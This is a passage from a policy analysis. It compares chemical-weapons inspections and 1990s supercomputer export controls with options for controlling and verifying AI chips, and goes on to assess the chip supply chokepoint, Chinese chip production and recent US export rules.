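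Chemistry makes it much easier to inspect a plant without exposing its commercial secrets. The OPCW's portable analyser has a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. An inspector can confirm that there is no sarin in a pipe without learning anything about the pesticide that is there. Traces also survive cleaning, so five days' notice of an inspection helps a cheat less than it might seem to.

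### Why the industry helped

The chemical industry's reputation suffered in the 1980s. Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and it had bought much of the equipment and many of the ingredients from Western firms. In 1989 Alcolac, a company in Maryland, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting thiodiglycol, which can be used to make mustard gas. Governments responded with export controls that differed from country to country, which complicated business for an industry that traded worldwide.

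A treaty with inspections was coming in some form, and chemical companies preferred to influence it. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in Geneva. In 1989 Australia brought governments and industry together at a conference in Canberra, and companies opened working plants for trial inspections. The industry's advice shaped the tonnage thresholds, the limits on visits and the protection of confidential information.

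The limits on trade gave companies another reason to support the treaty once it existed. If the United States had not joined, its firms would have lost the right to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to member countries. The Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports, and lobbied a divided Senate to ratify the treaty. The Senate did so by 74 votes to 26, five days before the treaty took effect.

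### Chlorine and other gaps

Chlorine disinfects drinking water and goes into PVC, and the world makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year. It is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, and it contains no carbon, so it doesn't count as an organic chemical either. Using it as a weapon still breaks the convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up its declared stockpile. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW later found that government forces had dropped chlorine on the towns of Talmenes in 2014 and Sarmin in 2015. Inspecting chlorine plants would not have stopped this, because a government can always give a civilian reason for having chlorine.

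The routine system also depends on what members declare. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed by Soviet chemists, poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. No member had declared any Novichok agents, and the schedules did not yet list them.

These failures happened outside the commercial plants that inspectors visit. No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. This may be because the checks deter diversion, or because governments wanting chemical weapons have had easier ways to get them. The inspection system has more clearly succeeded in getting thousands of private sites in competing countries to accept foreign inspectors as a normal part of business.

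### Security plans for supercomputers

Supercomputers were easy to keep track of in the 1980s. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that there were only a few in the world and that American firms made almost all of them. Japan was the other main producer, and in 1984 the US and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate sales to third countries.

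Buyers in less trusted countries had to accept restrictions on how they used the machine. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray supercomputer for forecasting the monsoon, after refusing to supply a faster model, and limited who could use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard terms in a later version:

- The buyer may run only approved work, and none on nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons.
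- The computer may not move, change hands or gain processing power without permission from Washington.
- Security staff monitor it round the clock, approve each user and remove any program that breaks the licence.
- Nobody may run programs on it remotely unless the US government has agreed.
- The buyer keeps usage logs for at least two years and admits American inspectors at short notice to examine the logs, the software and the list of users.

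These plans covered a machine's location, holder, users and purpose, as a declaration about AI chips would have to. But many commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate, and the American government did little to enforce the stricter terms. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, questioned the Commerce Department about enforcement in the late 1990s. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that officials said they no longer reviewed computer logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded the security plans as the exporter's responsibility.

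The security plan requirement is still in the export regulations, although the policy it belonged to has ended. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, current to August 2026, includes it for certain licence applications for high-performance computers.

### A threshold that kept rising

From the early 1990s, the rules defined a high-performance computer by its millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a rating calculated from the computer's design. Like total processing performance for AI chips, MTOPS measured peak speed rather than the speed of any real task. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete because mainstream machines were improving so fast.

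In 1996 the Clinton administration divided countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries that worried Washington, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers needed a licence for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The table tracks the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia.

| Announced or in force | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
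|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 to 2002 the limit doubled about every 15 months. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which means many home PCs would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules. A government review published by the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that widely available computers had exceeded the limits set in 1995.

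The government made the last increase in anticipation of servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, rather than in response to the existing market. GAO later found that such servers had not become widely available, and that the government had relied too heavily on evidence from computer companies and their trade associations. IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten manufacturers GAO surveyed had a 32-chip Itanium system at the time.

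In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a new formula and removed the section of its export regulations devoted to high-performance computers (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The new formula counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suits weapons simulation. Most AI training uses numbers with fewer bits, so the formula would leave out most of the arithmetic that makes an AI chip useful.

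### The level below which control fails

Before the 1996 changes, the Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a study from Stanford University. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) asked which computers a government could still control. Their approach remains useful for any product that keeps getting cheaper and faster.

A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), restated three premises that must all hold to justify a threshold. There must be work important to national security that a country cannot do properly without powerful computers. Some country of concern must have the scientific and military means to do that work. The computers must have features that make control possible.

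The premises put bounds on where the threshold can go. Call *L* the performance level below which control fails, and *A* the performance needed for the least demanding work that the government wants to prevent. A useful threshold *T* has to satisfy

*L* ≤ *T* ≤ *A*

If *T* is below *L*, the rule burdens exporters without stopping anyone. If *T* is above *A*, the buyer can do the forbidden work on a computer that needs no licence. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues put *L* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, and others at 10,000 or more. A threshold could therefore still work in 1995, but by 1997 it was expected to stop working for the less demanding programs.

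Goodman and colleagues judged how controllable a computer was by six factors: its power, how easily an owner could upgrade it, its size, the number sold, whether the maker sold it directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. Tracking became difficult between 200 and several thousand units. They also thought a model became uncontrollable after about two years on open sale, when its first owners began replacing it and the maker lost track of the old machines.

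*Building on the Basics* supplied much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. GAO objected that the study gave no data to show that the computers were uncontrollable and never calculated what control would cost. It also objected that no one had assessed how China or Russia might use the machines. GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and that their few Japanese and European rivals faced similar export rules at home.

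The criticism of the evidence was fair. "Uncontrollable" meant that control would cost more than the government was willing to pay, but nobody had worked out the cost. In a later report GAO asked the Commerce Department to define "controllability" and "widely available", but in 2006 McLoughlin and Fergusson found that both terms were still undefined in law and regulation. Goodman and colleagues were right about the trend, though, and GAO's own findings supported them within five years.

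### Visits required and visits made

The 1996 policy left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. Russia soon obtained 16 IBM computers for its nuclear weapons centre at Sarov without the necessary licences. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute in Changsha through a distributor in Hong Kong. Exporters' records did little to reveal such cases because some companies listed a reseller as the end user and "resale" as the end use.

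Congress responded in a defence act for fiscal 1998, which the president signed in November 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) implemented it. Exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and agencies had ten days to object. Within 30 days of shipping, the exporter had to report the user's name and address and the computer's model or serial numbers. The government then had to visit every Tier 3 computer above 2,000 MTOPS.

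GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) compared the computers exported in the first year with the visits completed.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| All | 390 | 104 | 27% |

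China accounted for two-thirds of the missing visits. It had refused all such checks on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when its trade ministry reached a non-binding arrangement with the Commerce Department. The arrangement did not cover the 105 computers already shipped. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate that a visit required, partly because the United States did not make exporters obtain the certificates until February 1999. Britain, France and Germany, all American allies, did not let American officials inspect either, but they did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

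All 104 completed visits were favourable, meaning an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its declared use. Another visit, not yet complete, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. So the visits could catch a diversion when officials carried them out.

The checks were much worse at showing how a computer was being used. Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing, and that finding out would take specialists and an intrusive search of its data. But about two-thirds of the agents surveyed for GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) said it was easy to judge whether buyers of digital computers and some other equipment were keeping to their licence conditions. The laboratory experts are more convincing, since few of the agents had any training in electronics.

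The Commerce Department warned in 1999 that it would soon be unable to visit every computer, because computers were becoming cheaper and more powerful. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for machines so old that they no longer needed a licence. The 2004 audit covered all goods with both civilian and military uses, and found that officials had completed 428 checks for 7,680 licences for countries of concern, or 6%. In 62 cases officials had recorded a favourable result without seeing the item. China still limited the number of visits each year.

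### Clusters of ordinary computers

The threshold applied to single computers, but users were learning to replace large computers with clusters, which split a problem across many cheap machines connected by a network. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had used readily available parts to build clusters with a performance of about 70,000 MTOPS, when the licence limit for China and Russia was 28,000. GAO's examples included a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

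GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. An analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. This made clusters less useful than single machines with the same MTOPS rating, but export controls on hardware could not stop operators from acquiring the labour and skill to run them.

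### Which precedent do AI chips resemble?

The OPCW succeeded even though it visited only about 5% of the industrial sites open to it each year, while American officials visited 27% of the computers on their list. But the country that bought the most computers was almost entirely exempt from the American visits. Under the convention, every member with declarable industry files declarations and is open to visits, including the members that wrote the rules. The OPCW's inspectors also work for an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found that multilateral ones used such bodies about ten times as often as bilateral ones. They argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political.

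An AI treaty could copy these features, but a national export control can't, because the buyer's government has promised nothing and gets nothing from admitting inspectors. Today's rules on AI chips share this limitation with the supercomputer policy.

Most of the OPCW's industrial work concerns chemicals that have civilian uses, such as phosgene. Dual use is therefore a less serious weakness in the comparison between chemicals and chips than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest. They contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with GPUs, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The real difficulty is that inspectors have no computing equivalent of the blinded analyser, a simple test that would reveal a forbidden training run and nothing else about the owner's work.

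The six factors from 1995 suggest that individual AI chips would be hard to control.

| Factor | Ordinary computers around 2000 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Caught up with controlled machines within a few years | Far ahead of most consumer chips, though a gaming card has crossed an American limit |
| Upgrading | Owners could add processors or build clusters | Designed to work in clusters of thousands |
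| Size | Fitted on a desk or in a cabinet | One fits in a suitcase, but thousands need a data centre |
| Number sold | Millions | Millions |
| Sales route | Direct and through resellers | Direct, through resellers and by cloud rental |
| Cheapest version | A household purchase | Tens of thousands of dollars for a leading model |

The prospects look better if the target of control is a large cluster. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 operations, and a violator wants to finish one in 100 days. That takes about 11,600 chips like the H100 running at full speed, and more in practice. With chips an eighth as fast, it takes about 93,000, along with the buildings, networking and electricity to run them. In 2000 a university could exceed the licence limit by linking personal computers, but a cluster on the treaty's scale is an industrial project. Clustering still helps a violator get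 round a limit on single chips, but a cluster that large is easier to find.

The supply of AI chips is also concentrated in a way that the supply of supercomputer components was not. In the 1990s, the market for finished supercomputers was concentrated, but the controls still failed because the competition came from microprocessors that companies made by the million for ordinary PCs. Governments had no central place to count those parts before they spread. TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, so governments could count them there. This advantage lasts only while ordinary chips remain a poor substitute for AI chips.

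The inequality *L* ≤ *T* ≤ *A* also works differently for AI, depending on what governments fear. In the 1990s, the forbidden work stayed much the same while computers improved, so *L* rose towards a fairly fixed *A*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing used to train leading AI models has doubled about every six months. If governments want to keep a rival away from the frontier, *A* therefore rises too, and there may always be room for a threshold. If they want to prevent a particular dangerous ability, better training methods will lower *A* while better chips raise *L*, and the room for a threshold will disappear faster than it did for supercomputers.

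Either way, the threshold would need frequent revision, which is easier for one government than for 193. Washington could raise its MTOPS limit at any time. The convention's members took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 and bring the change into force. It was their first addition to the schedules. At the pace of the late 1990s, a limit on computing would have needed to more than triple in 27 months.

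## How strong is the chokepoint on AI chips, and how long will it last?

A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control the steps needed to make the most powerful AI chips. China is building its own supply, but in 2026 Huawei, its leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. That is far too little to keep up with the largest AI developers, but already enough for dozens of training runs of 10^26 operations. The chokepoint is therefore much more effective at keeping a rival behind the frontier than at keeping anyone below a fixed limit on training compute.

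### Where the supply narrows

| Step | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 70% of the AI chip market | Huawei's best chip has about half the H100's peak speed |
| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | SMIC fits half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | About two generations behind |
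| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, the only maker | No machine of its own likely before 2030 |

Design is the least concentrated of these steps. The 70% figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), which also forecasts that Nvidia's share will fall as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI develop their own chips. Google already held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mostly in chips it had designed itself, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's main protection is its software, CUDA, which AI developers have tested and helped to improve for years. Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

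A fall in Nvidia's share of the AI chip market would do little to weaken the chokepoint, because TSMC also makes the chips that the big cloud companies design. But a registry that relied on Nvidia's sales records would miss a growing part of the market, which a registry that started at TSMC would cover.

Fabrication is hard to copy because a tiny defect can ruin a chip, and AI chips are very large. If fatal defects fall at random on a wafer with density *D*, the share of working chips of area *A* is roughly

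yield = e^(−*DA*)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work at the same defect density. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, joins two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimetres each, whereas its predecessor used two of about 665. At the example's defect density, the smaller size would raise the share of pieces that work from about 18% to 35%, but it leaves 40% less area for circuits on each chip.

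TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a silicon base with thousands of fine connections. China has a better chance of copying this step. Chinese firms such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and American export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond one chip on top of another.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory chips stacked in layers to supply the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. The shares in the table are estimates of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and they add up to slightly over 100% because of rounding. SK Hynix had 58% three months earlier. The three firms compete hard, but no fourth supplier has yet taken a noticeable share. China's largest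 memory maker, CXMT, is a serious producer of unstacked memory and took 9% of revenue in the whole market for dynamic memory in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Stacking the chips without spoiling too many of them is a separate skill, which CXMT is still learning.

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto wafers. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they make by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin and direct with exceptionally smooth mirrors. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to turn this technology into a product. The Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. Chinese chipmakers instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each wafer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. Epoch AI expects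 the reliance on DUV to limit SMIC, China's leading foundry, to 5-nanometre-class processes until at least the end of the decade. TSMC plans to start production on a 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028.

### Can suppliers really exclude anyone?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but the essay argues that smugglers evade controls on them and that the lead of a few Western and Asian firms is temporary. Controls also give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. On this view, export controls can delay the technology's spread, but governments are mistaken if they expect to prevent it.

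Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the chokepoint is strong. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The chip firms are all in the United States or in places friendly to it, so a small group of governments could restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that accept safeguards. Belfield takes the firms' high profits as evidence that they are hard to displace, since those profits should have attracted successful competitors by now.

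The nuclear half of the AI Frontiers argument is weak. Nuclear control rested on enrichment and reprocessing, not on the finite, geographically concentrated raw materials to which the argument attributes it. Enrichment and reprocessing are industrial skills, like chipmaking, and the Khan network showed that such skills can spread. Governments have been able to restrict access to nuclear material only partly, and only with continued effort.

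Belfield's comparison also overstates how much more concentrated the supply of chips is, because the dual-use list covers equipment such as pumps and valves, not the fissile material itself. Four groups dominate commercial enrichment, which makes enriched uranium nearly as concentrated as advanced chips. The figures are more useful for judging how easily someone could build a rival supply. Khan could shop around for centrifuge parts because many companies made them, whereas only one company sells EUV machines.

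The two sides also differ on how long a buyer could last on stockpiles after being cut off. Belfield argues that leading AI chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within a few years. This makes them easier to control than uranium, which keeps indefinitely. But the parts and machines used to make chips become obsolete more slowly. In the last months of 2024, before new American controls on memory took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Huawei chips and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

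### What China can make

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and they are much more powerful on average. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

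Much of the 2026 output depends on foreign memory or on doing without HBM.

| Huawei chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. HBM is the bottleneck because SMIC can make plenty of processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, earlier forecast that SMIC would have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies.

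Tom's Hardware places the Ascend 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI estimates that it has half the H100's performance. They may disagree partly because of the number format. The chip performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, close to the H100's rate on 8-bit numbers. Total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length, is about 8,000 for the Ascend 950 and 16,000 for the H100, in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

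The 950DT compares better with Nvidia's chips for running models than for training them. How fast a large model runs often depends more on how fast the chip reads its memory than on how fast it calculates. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, a buyer gets the same memory speed per dollar from either. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the year's estimated production. Leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

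Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. These counts overstate Huawei's advantage, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, but traffic across Huawei's system passes through shared connections that may become congested.

China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should grow quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 it would have only 11 times as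 much HBM, but its better chips would get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be around one million H100-equivalents a year.

In Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. To catch up after that, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has used the technique in a phone chip, where heat and defects are easier to manage, and plans the first Ascend chip with it for 2030. Nvidia is likely to ship stacked chips with finer circuits in 2028.

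AI Frontiers is right that China is finding substitutes, but they are arriving slowly. Export controls have given China a stronger motive to develop its own chips while restricting the machines and memory it needs to make them. So far, the restrictions have affected the gap with Nvidia more than the stronger motive has.

A treaty with a fixed limit of 10^26 operations could not rely on the Western chokepoint to stop China from breaking it. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 alone equals 76 clusters that could each perform that many operations in 100 days (11,600 H100s per cluster). The number falls to perhaps 25 to 40 if the chips run at a third to a half of their peak. Other countries have fewer options. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt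 qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

### Scarcity by licence

China's shortage of chips also depends on what Washington allows Nvidia to sell and what Beijing allows Chinese companies to buy. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the Commerce Department issuing licences case by case (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). The US government was to receive a quarter of the proceeds.

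By 11 May 2026, the US had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nvidia's H200 calculates as fast as its H100 and has more memory. If most of the approved chips were H200s, the licences covered about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

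None of those chips had shipped by that date. According to the business site Forkast, the US had approved sales to ten large Chinese firms, but China's regulators had not yet cleared them. Beijing wants Chinese buyers to support domestic suppliers, and relying on Nvidia would expose those buyers to the next policy change in Washington. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it took in $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

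This record makes it harder to use chip sales as an incentive. Belfield's proposed agreement would offer access to advanced chips in return for accepting safeguards. That offer is less attractive to a government that is already discouraging purchases, and it is hard to trust if the seller may withdraw it within a year. Nuclear suppliers faced similar doubts, but a utility that had bought a reactor needed fuel for decades and had few alternatives.

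### The MATCH Act

Controls on chipmaking equipment have wider gaps than controls on chips. Five large toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 39% of their total revenue, according to a House committee report covered in AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). The committee found that China bought 70% of the advanced DUV machines ASML sold that year, up from 26% in 2022. More than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese plants, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

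Allied governments have also applied different rules. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced chip plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Servicing matters because lithography machines need regular maintenance, software updates and spare parts.

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the April version would ban exports of advanced DUV machines to anywhere in China. The government would also refuse, by default, licences to supply any plant belonging to five named Chinese companies, including SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. The Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers would have 150 days to adopt matching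 controls. If they did not, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology.

The bill is not yet law, but by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The reporter Maggie Eastland reported that negotiators had softened the bill's terms on servicing. Companies would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, whereas the original text would have barred them from doing so.

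The Act would come too late to keep DUV machines out of China, but it could slow the growth in memory production that the forecasts for 2028 and 2030 depend on. Its success depends on allies that oppose it. The Dutch government has asked for the bill's withdrawal, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Critics quoted by IO+ warn that Chinese firms cut off from maintenance might take the machines apart and copy them. Beijing has also issued decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML could be penalized in China for complying with the Act.

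### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms weaken the chokepoint without anyone building a factory. The number of chips a training run needs is

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *t*)

where *C* is the total number of operations, *s* the speed each chip achieves and *t* the length of the run. Progress in algorithms lowers *C*, and progress in hardware raises *s*. A 100-day run that needs 11,600 H100s would take only about 3,000 of the average chip that Nvidia makes in 2026. Suppose that better methods halve the operations needed for the same ability every year. Three years later, about 370 of those chips would be enough, and they would fit in six of Nvidia's standard racks.

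Developers can also reuse others' work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, usually takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. A company could train a large model above a legal threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled version that falls below the threshold. Letting a model reason longer when it runs can further improve its abilities without more training. Rules tied to training compute would miss all three methods.

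Efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips, since a leading developer can use the same gains to train a better model. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep growing and could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's entire output for that year might not be enough for one such run. Belfield accepts that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if scaling stopped improving models or if algorithms improved enough to replace it. AI Frontiers considers that a real possibility, and adds that states will have less reason to collect restricted chips if cheaper open models can do most commercial and military work.

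Chip controls therefore only give governments some time after the first model gains a specific dangerous ability, such as helping to design a weapon, before many people can train a model with the same ability.

### Is time running out to build controls in?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments have limited time to require verification features in chips, because they can do so only while a few firms make nearly all the chips. But some of the features a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant counter of operations, do not yet have working prototypes. The paper cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the new chips to become widespread. If development began when the paper was published in April 2026, the new chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

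A programme that started now would deliver its chips after the period for which the Western lead looks secure, around the time Huawei hopes to have stacked processors and a large domestic memory supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but is much less certain about what follows. The paper's evidence on concentration dates from 2023, but newer figures support its main point.

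The four years for deployment may be too pessimistic, though. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, roughly doubling each year. At that rate, each year's production roughly equals everything made before it. After one year, a feature included in every new chip would cover about half of all the computing power Nvidia had ever sold, and after two years it would cover about three-quarters. There would still be enough older chips without the feature for many training runs.

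Mandatory features could shorten the lead by giving buyers who distrust American controls another reason to prefer Chinese chips once Huawei can supply them. The paper cites a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up a rival's own development and very loose ones encourage evasion.

Losing the lead would end the power to impose controls on China, but it would not make verification impossible. Counting chips depends more on having few producers than on which country they are in. China's supply is also concentrated. SMIC makes most of the advanced processors and CXMT most of the HBM, although Huawei is building its own chip plants. If Beijing joined an agreement, inspectors could start counting chips at those factories as well as at TSMC. They would need China's consent to enter, and Huawei would have to build the same verification features into its chips as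 Nvidia does.

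## Have export controls been able to follow chips after sale?

American export controls on AI chips work fairly well up to the first sale and poorly after it. Since 2022 the United States has extended them from chips shipped to China to chips that Chinese companies buy anywhere, and then to chips that those companies only rent. Each extension depends on facts that are harder for an exporter to learn, such as who owns a customer's parent company or who is logging in to a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people to check those facts, and its officers cannot enter a building abroad without permission.

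### From where a chip goes to who uses it

| Rule | Main change | What a licence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips for China | The chip and its destination |
| October 2023 | Added more chips, dozens of countries and the foreign branches of Chinese companies | Also the buyer's ultimate parent company |
| January 2025 (never enforced) | Required licences worldwide, with exceptions for allies and small orders | Also the quantity |
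| November 2026 | Added five countries, and data centres that serve Chinese companies | Also who uses the computing power |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, which it could sell in China until the rule changed. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. If a large chip is split into four, each has a quarter of the TPP but the same density.

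According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS had seen Chinese organisations get restricted items through third countries. The 2023 rule therefore required licences for exports to dozens more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also covered any company whose ultimate parent was based in China, wherever that company took delivery.

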